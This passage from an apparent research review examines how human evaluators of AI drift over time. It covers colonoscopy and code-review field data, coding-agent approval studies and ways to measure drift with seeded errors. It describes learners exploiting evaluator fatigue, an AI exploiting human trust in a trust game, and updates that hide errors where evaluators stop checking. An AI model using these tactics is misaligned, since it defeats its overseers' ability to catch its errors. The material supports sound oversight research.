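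In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary tended to put rewards on the target when a person was about to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so people discovered more rewards on the target.

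That task lets the adversary control feedback as well as timing. In another experiment, the adversary could decide only when rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. In each of 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. They made an average of 11.7 errors (3.3%) with the adversary's order and 9.5 (2.7%) with a random one. Rare shapes were equally common in both orders, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain the difference unless local runs of common shapes triggered it.

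The effect is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two orders, which weakens the comparison. They collected the random-order data first because they needed it to train the adversary. The adversary's strategy also suggests that it mainly exploited a decline that was already happening. In the random-order data, people tended to make more mistakes on rare shapes late in the task, and the adversary moved more of these shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, since bunching them would probably have kept people alert.

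A learner could gain in the same way without making its evaluator less skilled. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of wrong outputs in the morning and 60% in the afternoon. Out of ten wrong outputs, the evaluator misses an average of three if they are split evenly between morning and afternoon, and four if they all come in the afternoon.

In a third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the AI. The investment tripled, and the AI decided how much to return. An AI trained to maximise its own earnings built trust by returning a lot at first, then exploited it by sharply reducing its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. This resembles the two-round example of a learner that gains from sending easy cases first. The same model of human behaviour could also be used to help people. When the researchers trained another AI to make the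 two players' earnings equal, it reduced the gap between them.

How well the adversary steered its target depended on how closely its model matched that target. An adversary trained on human data steered the simulated human to the target square 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues also judged that training an adversary directly on live people would take too many trials. Records of past ratings could be used to build a simulated evaluator, but an ordinary RLHF reward model scores each output without representing what the evaluator has already seen. A learner trained against it is therefore not rewarded for preparing the evaluator to accept later outputs. A system could learn such tactics only over repeated batches of ratings or by training on people's whole histories.

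### Updates that make experience out of date

Evaluators can also do worse when the learner changes and they don't adapt. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) examines updates that make an AI more accurate but invalidate what its users have learned about when it is wrong.

Suppose half of an AI's outputs concern medicine and half concern law. The old version is always right about medicine and right 60% of the time about law, so it is 80% accurate overall. Its evaluator has learned this, so they approve every medical output and carefully check every legal one, catching all the errors. The new version is always right about law but right only 80% of the time about medicine, so its overall accuracy rises to 90%. If the evaluator keeps checking in the same way, they miss all the errors, which make up 10% of outputs.

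Approval-based training would favour this update, because evaluators approved 80% of the old version's outputs and approve all of the new one's. An update that halved the errors about law and added none about medicine would be just as accurate, but evaluators would approve only 90% of its outputs. Training can therefore move errors to areas that evaluators have learned not to check, even though the evaluators are as skilled as before.

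Evaluators can relearn an AI's weaknesses if they notice that it has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced update. In an online experiment, 252 people each searched for matches to eight historical photographs using a face-recognition model. The software randomly used an old or a new model for each search, and after each search people said whether the model had changed since the previous one.

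People correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had, and in 62% of cases where it hadn't. The difference should have been visible, because the old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20. People saw the counts side by side when making the comparison, but the counts did not measurably affect their answers. They relied mainly on how accurate each model had seemed, which varied from photo to photo.

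The new model was much better in the researchers' tests but improved people's decisions only modestly. People found 63% of the matches in the new model's results, compared with 56% in the old model's, and wrongly reported a match about as often with either. These percentages leave out some of the benefit, because they count only matches that the model had retrieved, and the new model retrieved more. The experiment doesn't test the harm in the medical and legal example, because people had only a few searches to learn either model's weaknesses.

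Mohanty and colleagues also had ten regular users of a photo-identification site knowingly switch between the two models for two weeks. Most preferred the new model, but they formed conflicting theories about how the two differed. Some thought, for example, that the old model gave more weight to hats. Announcing an update may therefore not be enough, because an evaluator with a wrong theory of what changed could check the wrong outputs more carefully.

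### Predictions that people made true

If evaluators adapt to a learner, the learner can seem to improve without changing. Naito and Shirado (2026) demonstrated this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The contents were fixed before the player chose, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

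In one experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the outcome of each. A supposed AI always predicted that people in one group would take only Box B and that people in the other would take both boxes. No system was learning or making real predictions, but overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. The first group's choices stayed about the same.

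Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't require faith in AI. In the second group, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing. People could learn from that to take both boxes, whatever they believed about the AI. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy also stayed roughly constant.

Evaluators' agreement with a learner could rise in a similar way if they adapt to it. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the network answered "more sad" for 65% of sets. If a person who gave that answer half the time began giving it 61% of the time, their agreement with the network would rise from 50% to about 53%, even if neither could see the faces. A developer who measured accuracy by agreement with humans would record an improvement in the network, although only the person had changed.

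### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion measure more directly whether an AI can change people's minds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

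But opinion is an imperfect measure of accuracy. There may be no correct view of an economic policy, and a person who changes their mind may have heard a good argument. Even when a view is clearly right or wrong, one opinion doesn't show how accurately someone judges hundreds of cases.

People may also hold political views for reasons that a chatbot doesn't affect, such as loyalty to a party. An evaluator judging an unfamiliar legal argument or program has no such attachment to a particular verdict, so their judgment could be easier to change. But they can sometimes run a test or look up a fact that may correct them, which is rarely possible with a political opinion.

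A learner can also make an evaluator less accurate without persuading them of anything. In the flight simulation, people missed failures because they had stopped watching the gauges closely, and a survey of their opinions about gauges would not have detected this lapse in attention.

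## Field records from colonoscopy and code review

Most of the experiments described so far ended within an hour or two. Hospitals and software projects keep records that span months or years, so researchers can follow professionals in their ordinary work before and long after an AI arrives. But the patients and the workload can also change around the time the AI arrives, and either change can be mistaken for a change in skill.

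### What a detection rate measures

The most detailed field evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so clinics track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 314,872 procedures that linked each additional percentage point in this rate to a 3% lower risk of cancer.

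Detection software analyses the video as the camera moves and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Across 44 randomised trials that Spadaccini and colleagues cite, the adenoma detection rate was 36.7% without the software and 44.7% with it. Those trials don't show whether doctors who have worked with the software find fewer adenomas once it is off.

A detection rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma. Suppose 40% of patients have one and the doctor finds one in 70% of those patients. The detection rate is then 28%. It would drop to 22.4% if the doctor became worse and found one in only 56% of them, or if the doctor stayed just as good but only 32% of patients had an adenoma.

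### A fall in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of almost exactly this size. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 in a randomised trial, which switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

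The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53–0.89).

After the software arrived, whether a doctor had its help depended only on the date, so a comparison of AI days with other days is fairly trustworthy. A comparison with the months before the software arrived is less trustworthy. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. The adjustment can only partly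 correct for this, because the researchers did not know the reason for 37% of the referrals.

On the days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the software arrived. If the software helps as much as it did in the trials, the rate with AI among the earlier patients would have been about 34%. Detection with AI was therefore about nine points lower than expected, so whatever went wrong seems to have affected both the days with AI and the days without it.

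A change in the patients would explain why the detection rate was lower than expected even with the software on. So would poorer handling of the camera, since the software can't flag a polyp that the doctor never brings into view. But if the doctors had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the boxes the software draws around polyps should have made up for much of the loss. A change in the patients is therefore a serious alternative to deskilling as an explanation, although the expected rate is uncertain because studies of routine practice often find less benefit from the software than trials do.

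Budzyń and colleagues suggest that working with AI may also have lowered doctors' unassisted detection rates in earlier trials, which would make the software look more helpful than it is.

The fall was largest in the centre that had started highest, where the rate dropped 12 points from 39.7%. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some of that drop would probably have happened anyway. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most doctors did too few procedures to tell which of them had changed.

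The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. The doctors may mainly have missed small growths, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the interval around this result includes a rise or fall of about half.

Even if the doctors did get worse, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may just have looked less carefully on days without the boxes, a lapse that should be reversible. Participants in the flight simulation similarly stopped watching their gauges, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on.

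In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another reading, *skill reallocation*. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. If so, something else should have improved, but the study found no clear sign of that. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

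### Doctors tested after the AI had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

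With AI, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% (adjusted odds ratio 1.43 [1.11–1.84]). The experienced doctors' rate did not improve; it was 28.3% before AI and 26.7% with it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

The table compares the experienced doctors in the two studies.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
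|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked without AI | On days between AI days | After the AI had gone for good |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, measured by eye |
| Procedures before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Detection rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

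The two results could be consistent even though only one is statistically significant. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both. At that ratio, a doctor who started at 28% would drop to about 24%. Dividing the Norwegian odds ratio by the Polish one gives 1.35, with an interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.86, so chance could explain the difference between the studies.

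Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a change of five percentage points. Their interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about that size, from 28% to 23%. The estimate of 0.93 accounts for differences between doctors but not for changes in their patients. By the last phase, fewer patients were having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer. Such patients have new polyps unusually often, so this change could explain part of the small decline.

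The studies also measured different things. If doctors who get used to the software mainly overlook tiny growths, only the Polish measure would show it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

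A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, and so had little to lose when it was removed. They detected no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI, which makes them a better test of what happens when it is taken away. Their rate rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% after the AI was removed, but most of the rise came from changes in each doctor's share of the procedures. The three of the seven doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. If every doctor had kept exactly their initial rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The model adjusts for this and gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79–1.34).

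That flat result could hide a loss. Procedures in the last phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, so the doctors had time to improve through ordinary practice. Patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more common. Without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can tell how much the doctors would have improved without it.

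Pedersen and colleagues make a similar complaint about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced and the best doctors kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but doctors can get better or worse over three years for many reasons.

### Trainees who learned with AI

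*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors at one Polish centre who had trained with AI later detected more polyps without it than doctors who had trained without AI, though they might have been expected to detect fewer. Each group had three doctors. In the first 1,000 procedures that each doctor did alone after training, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile polyps, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

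Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly from the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones. The AI-trained doctors took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, which fits this account, though withdrawal time was missing for 38% of procedures. An alert also gives trainees feedback by showing them a possible polyp to examine for themselves.

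The study covers 6,000 patients, but it effectively compares three doctors with three others. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research with rates from 14% to 36%. If trainees' true rates have a standard deviation of five points, the gap between two random groups of three has a standard deviation of about four points, so a five-point gap would not be unusual. The doctors also had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of how well they detected adenomas during training.

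In all three studies, the software was a commercial product that did not learn from the doctors who used it.

Sánchez (2026) reviews AI's effects on doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not show how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy, where the evidence gives good reason to test doctors without AI from time to time but little reason to think they steadily lose their skill.

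### Reviewers of AI-written code

Code review comes closer to the work of an evaluator, because the reviewer judges something that an AI has produced. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, a proposed change to a program is called a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

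These reviewers approved 27.9% of the AI's changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

The reviews also became less detailed. From the first tenth to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words fell by 28%. The typical wait between the submission of a change and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

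Yu and colleagues think this pattern best fits habituation under a growing workload. A reviewer who has approved many harmless changes stops looking closely, and a backlog makes each new change wait longer and get less attention when reviewed. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened in the laboratory studies of complacency, but a reviewer with well-founded trust could leave the same record.

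The agents' developers updated them during 2025. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would approve more of it and find less to criticise. Yu and colleagues infer that the changes had not become easier to review because their size stayed about the same, but changes of the same size can differ widely in quality. The people assigning tasks to an agent may also have learned which ones it does well.

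A reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer has good reason to check less. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' argument that reviewers with rational trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers have less to write when they approve something. Suppose approvals had no comments and all other reviews had an average of 1.4. The rise in approvals would then reduce the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, even if every reviewer read as carefully as before. The same effect could explain why the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Comparing early and late comments on approved changes alone would be more informative.

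Workload alone could raise approvals, without habit or trust. Asking for changes means explaining what is wrong and reviewing the code again later, so a reviewer with a long queue saves time by approving. But the waiting time can't show how busy a reviewer was or how long they spent reading, because it also includes nights, weekends and time the change spent in the queue.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's decisions. Approval was more closely related to how many reviews the person had already done than to the date. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that everyone's agents improved at the same time. A reviewer's experience always grows with time, and the typical reviewer contributed just 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

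In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore seem to have changed how they treated AI-written code in particular, or that code changed. However, the comparison uses monthly totals rather than following individuals, and human-written changes may have become harder, and so less readily approved, if agents took over the simple jobs.

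Comparing how many faulty changes the reviewers approved early and late would distinguish the explanations, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. The share of faulty changes that reviewers approve should rise with habituation or overload, but need not rise if their trust is justified. It is also unknown whether any of these reviews helped train the agents, so the study can't show whether approving faulty code led to more of it.

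### Approving an agent's actions

People who run a coding agent on their own computer make smaller and faster decisions than code reviewers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

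Anthropic describes this as a move from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. That could be sensible, because a person watching the whole task may notice a wrong direction that single approvals would not reveal. But people who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas those who approve every step can just refuse one. We should therefore expect more interruptions even if people pay no more attention. The figures also don't show how many of the agent's mistakes either group caught.

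The approval data also don't show that experience changed anyone. Anthropic limited them to people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and published the study the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred from the start to let the agent work without approving each action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less flattering picture of human approval. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of its plans, so the form of the request seems to affect how often people refuse. Plans are rarer and more interesting than single commands, though, and people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it contains an error. A 97% approval rate could also be correct if nearly all the commands were safe.

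Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that approval prompts are a poor safeguard, because the correct answer was known and the errors were obvious. The decline over a session is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly all along. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which would help show whether they had become more lenient or had stopped reading.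 The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. An automated classifier now reviews the agent's actions by default for most subscribers, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the commands the classifier let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A fairer comparison would use people who had been told to look for danger and had something at stake.

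By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had already written rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance, and 5% had approved every command. Such rules let users choose which requests they see. The classifier changes the mix again, because users are now asked mainly about actions that it has blocked and that the agent can't avoid. Users may pay more attention to fewer, more suspicious requests than to a stream of routine ones, but Anthropic's data predate this change and can't confirm that they do.

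Neither dataset shows whether users' approvals trained the agent.

### Tutors who oversaw a learning assistant

How the work feels after several weeks may affect how well people do it, but counts of approvals show little of this. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course's 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI assistant. Each week, every tutor read at least five of these conversations and wrote down how the assistant should have behaved.

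The tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The comments had none for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery.

In the ninth week, the researchers turned the most common comments into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep its explanations short and give less away in its hints. They also gave the tutors a better interface, with comments on their feedback and a page for discussing difficult cases. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors reported more mastery and the eighth reported no change. Because the researchers had changed several things at once, the improvement may not have come from the assistant's response to the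 feedback. The tutors still complained that they could not see what their work achieved.

Unlike the polyp detectors, this system changed in response to its evaluators, but only once, and through written instructions rather than retraining. This was not enough for the tutors and the assistant to adapt to each other repeatedly, and the change came too late to show how the tutors would have responded over months.

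One new feature let tutors filter the conversations and choose which to review. They liked being able to concentrate on the most stimulating ones. This probably made the work more bearable, but it also meant that their feedback no longer represented what students typically saw. If the assistant had kept learning from that feedback, it could have improved in long and unusual conversations while a dull, common fault went unreported.

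Several tutors also valued the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk that evaluators who learn a subject from the system will come to judge the system by its own standards.

The study did not measure whether the tutors became more or less accurate, which would have been hard without an agreed standard for what counted as an error. The tutors disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do, and one noticed having called something a problem in one chat and its opposite a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone responsible for the course first has to decide how the assistant should behave.

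## How to measure a change in the evaluator

Doctors found fewer adenomas and reviewers approved more code, but the patients and the code may have changed as well as the doctors and reviewers. To separate these explanations, researchers have to decide in advance what to hold constant.

### What each design holds constant

The most direct method is to give evaluators the same cases, with known answers, every few months. A lower score then can't be due to harder outputs, but people may remember the cases, which can hide a decline. Rotating between several sets of cases reduces this problem only if the sets are equally hard. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the hardest defect had a fix rate of 8% and the easiest 75%. If a later test swapped the easiest defect for the hardest in 15% of its cases, the average would fall by ten points even if nobody's ability had changed.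 People also concentrate when they know they are being tested, so this method measures what they can do and may miss complacency.

A developer can plant seeded cases in live work, unannounced, to measure evaluators' ordinary attention. These cases can go out of date, because evaluators may still catch errors like those the model made in January while missing the subtler ones it makes in June. Replacing the cases keeps the test relevant but means that later results come from different cases, so a developer can keep some and replace the rest. Some seeded cases should be correct outputs, so that the developer can also count false alarms. Without that count, a drop in detected errors could mean either that evaluators have become worse at telling good outputs from bad or that they have become less willing to flag errors.

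Seeds can also be too easy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalysed a dataset of people's labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Nine annotators had passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their session. Mou and colleagues were looking for such falls, so chance may explain some of them, but the checks missed any that were real.

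Periods without AI measure unassisted accuracy, which seeded cases don't do if the AI's verdict is still on the screen. Choosing the periods at random makes them comparable with the AI-assisted periods around them, but not with the months before the AI arrived, which was the difficulty in the Polish colonoscopy study. Several days in a row without AI are more informative than one because they show how quickly accuracy recovers. If it recovers within a day or two, a lapse of attention probably caused the drop, since lost skill should take longer to rebuild.

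A developer can randomly assign evaluators to different query policies or displays and compare the groups, so that anything that affects all evaluators at once, such as a new model or new guidelines, doesn't distort the comparison. One group might get the cases the model is least sure about and another a random selection. Everyone then has to take the same test, because scores from the work itself would reflect the different cases. Dropout is still a problem, as it was with DeepMind's raters, because hard cases may make weaker evaluators quit. The comparison also can't show whether both groups got worse unless everyone took a test at the start.

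A developer who never recorded a starting score can still compare experienced evaluators with new hires by having both judge the same outputs. Differences in the outputs then can't explain a gap in scores, but the experienced group includes only people who stayed, and the developer may have hired different kinds of people in different years. Equal scores wouldn't prove that nothing had changed, because the experienced evaluators' gains in knowledge may have offset their losses in vigilance.

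### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded cases. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear, so ordinary work reveals little about who would find one. *Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The software records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss, and European rules prescribe extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

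The largest analysis of such records covers 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared the TIP scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. When a screener's TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. TIP therefore helps identify the better screeners, but it overstates how much screeners catch, because they found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real ones.

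Buser and colleagues also calculated how many fictional threats a score needs. They used *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

In the first six months, 93 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Decisions about individuals ideally need 0.9, which took 357 threats. By the last six months, most screeners were catching nearly every threat and their scores had bunched together, so a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw in half a year.

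The average hit rate rose over the four years, but this doesn't prove that screeners got better at finding threats. Experience, training, staff selection and familiarity with the images could each explain the rise. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images, with four views of each item, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. An average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, so anyone who stayed throughout would have seen the same items several times. Buser and colleagues also could not rule out that screeners had become more willing to press the button, because they had no usable record of false alarms. The machines counted rejected bags, but many of those were rejected for breaking other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

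Some fictional threats also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot badly merged images could score well without becoming better at finding bombs.

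TIP also changes the people it measures. It makes targets less rare and gives immediate feedback, and both can move a person's criterion. This helps security, but a company that started seeding errors to look for drift might partly reduce the drift and conclude that there had never been any. Buser and colleagues also mention that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fictional threat.

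Researchers have used TIP to detect changes within a single shift by pooling data from many screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster. The European Union limits screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time.

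### Strict raters and weak essays

TIP works because someone knows where the fictional threats are. Exam boards have no such key for essays, and a low mark may mean a weak student, a hard question or a strict rater. The *many-facet Rasch model* separates these influences. If P_k is the probability that an essay gets a score of k, then

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − β − τ_k,

where θ is the student's ability, δ the difficulty of the question, β the severity of the rater and τ_k the extra difficulty of moving up from k − 1 to k. To look for drift, researchers give each rater a separate β for each period.

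For an evaluator who accepts or rejects outputs, the model reduces to an equation in which the log-odds of acceptance equal the output's quality minus the evaluator's severity. Suppose all of January's outputs have a quality of 1.5 and two evaluators each have a severity of 0.5. The log-odds are 1, so each evaluator accepts 73% of the outputs. In June, the first evaluator accepts only 50% of a new batch. The log-odds have dropped to 0, either because quality has fallen by 1 or because severity has risen by 1.

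If the second evaluator still accepts 73% of the same batch, the first has become stricter relative to the second. But quality may have fallen while the first evaluator stayed the same and the second became more lenient. To find out, both have to judge some of January's outputs again. If the first evaluator now accepts only 50% of those, their standard has changed. Repeating outputs matters most when all the evaluators work with the same learner, because if their standards shift in the same way, they will continue to agree with one another.

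Drift is often gradual, so newer versions of the model assume that a rater's severity in one period is close to what it was in the last. This makes the estimates more accurate when data are scarce. But severity is much like a criterion, so an evaluator can lose sensitivity without a change in average severity. For example, someone who starts guessing may accept more bad outputs and reject more good ones in equal numbers. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) therefore distinguishes several kinds of drift, including a growing tendency to avoid or favour extreme scores, and the effects of practice and fatigue. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) applies measures of changing accuracy and changing use of the scale to ratings from a 2002 American exam in English literature.

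### How many seeded errors it takes

Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of errors and the developer wants to notice if this falls to 70%. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real fall 80% of the time (its *power*). The number of seeded errors required in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

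where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. At one seeded error per 50 items, the evaluator has to judge about 14,500 items in each period. At 200 items a day, that takes more than three months.

The evaluator may be changing during those months. If the catch rate falls steadily from 80% to 70% over two consecutive periods, it averages 77.5% in the first and 72.5% in the second. With 290 seeded errors in each period, the test would detect that difference less than a third of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,170 errors per period. Seeding one item in ten would reach that number sooner, but it would also make errors more common, which could change how the evaluator judges.

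Even then, a lower catch rate doesn't show that sensitivity has fallen. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.37. To detect that drop with the same power, the developer needs about 610 seeded errors and 610 outputs known to be right in each period.

Pooling results from thirty evaluators, who each meet ten seeded errors in 500 items, gives 300 results and can reveal an average fall in the catch rate within days. It can't show whose catch rate fell, because an evaluator who still catches 80% of errors will catch seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. The average can also hide a serious problem. If three of the thirty fell from 80% to 40%, the group's catch rate would drop by only four points.

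The data are poorer for the people who check AI agents inside AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose seeding flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They cite two precedents: threat image projection (TIP) in airport screening, and the requirement that American clinical laboratories test samples whose known results are withheld from them. They know of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers.

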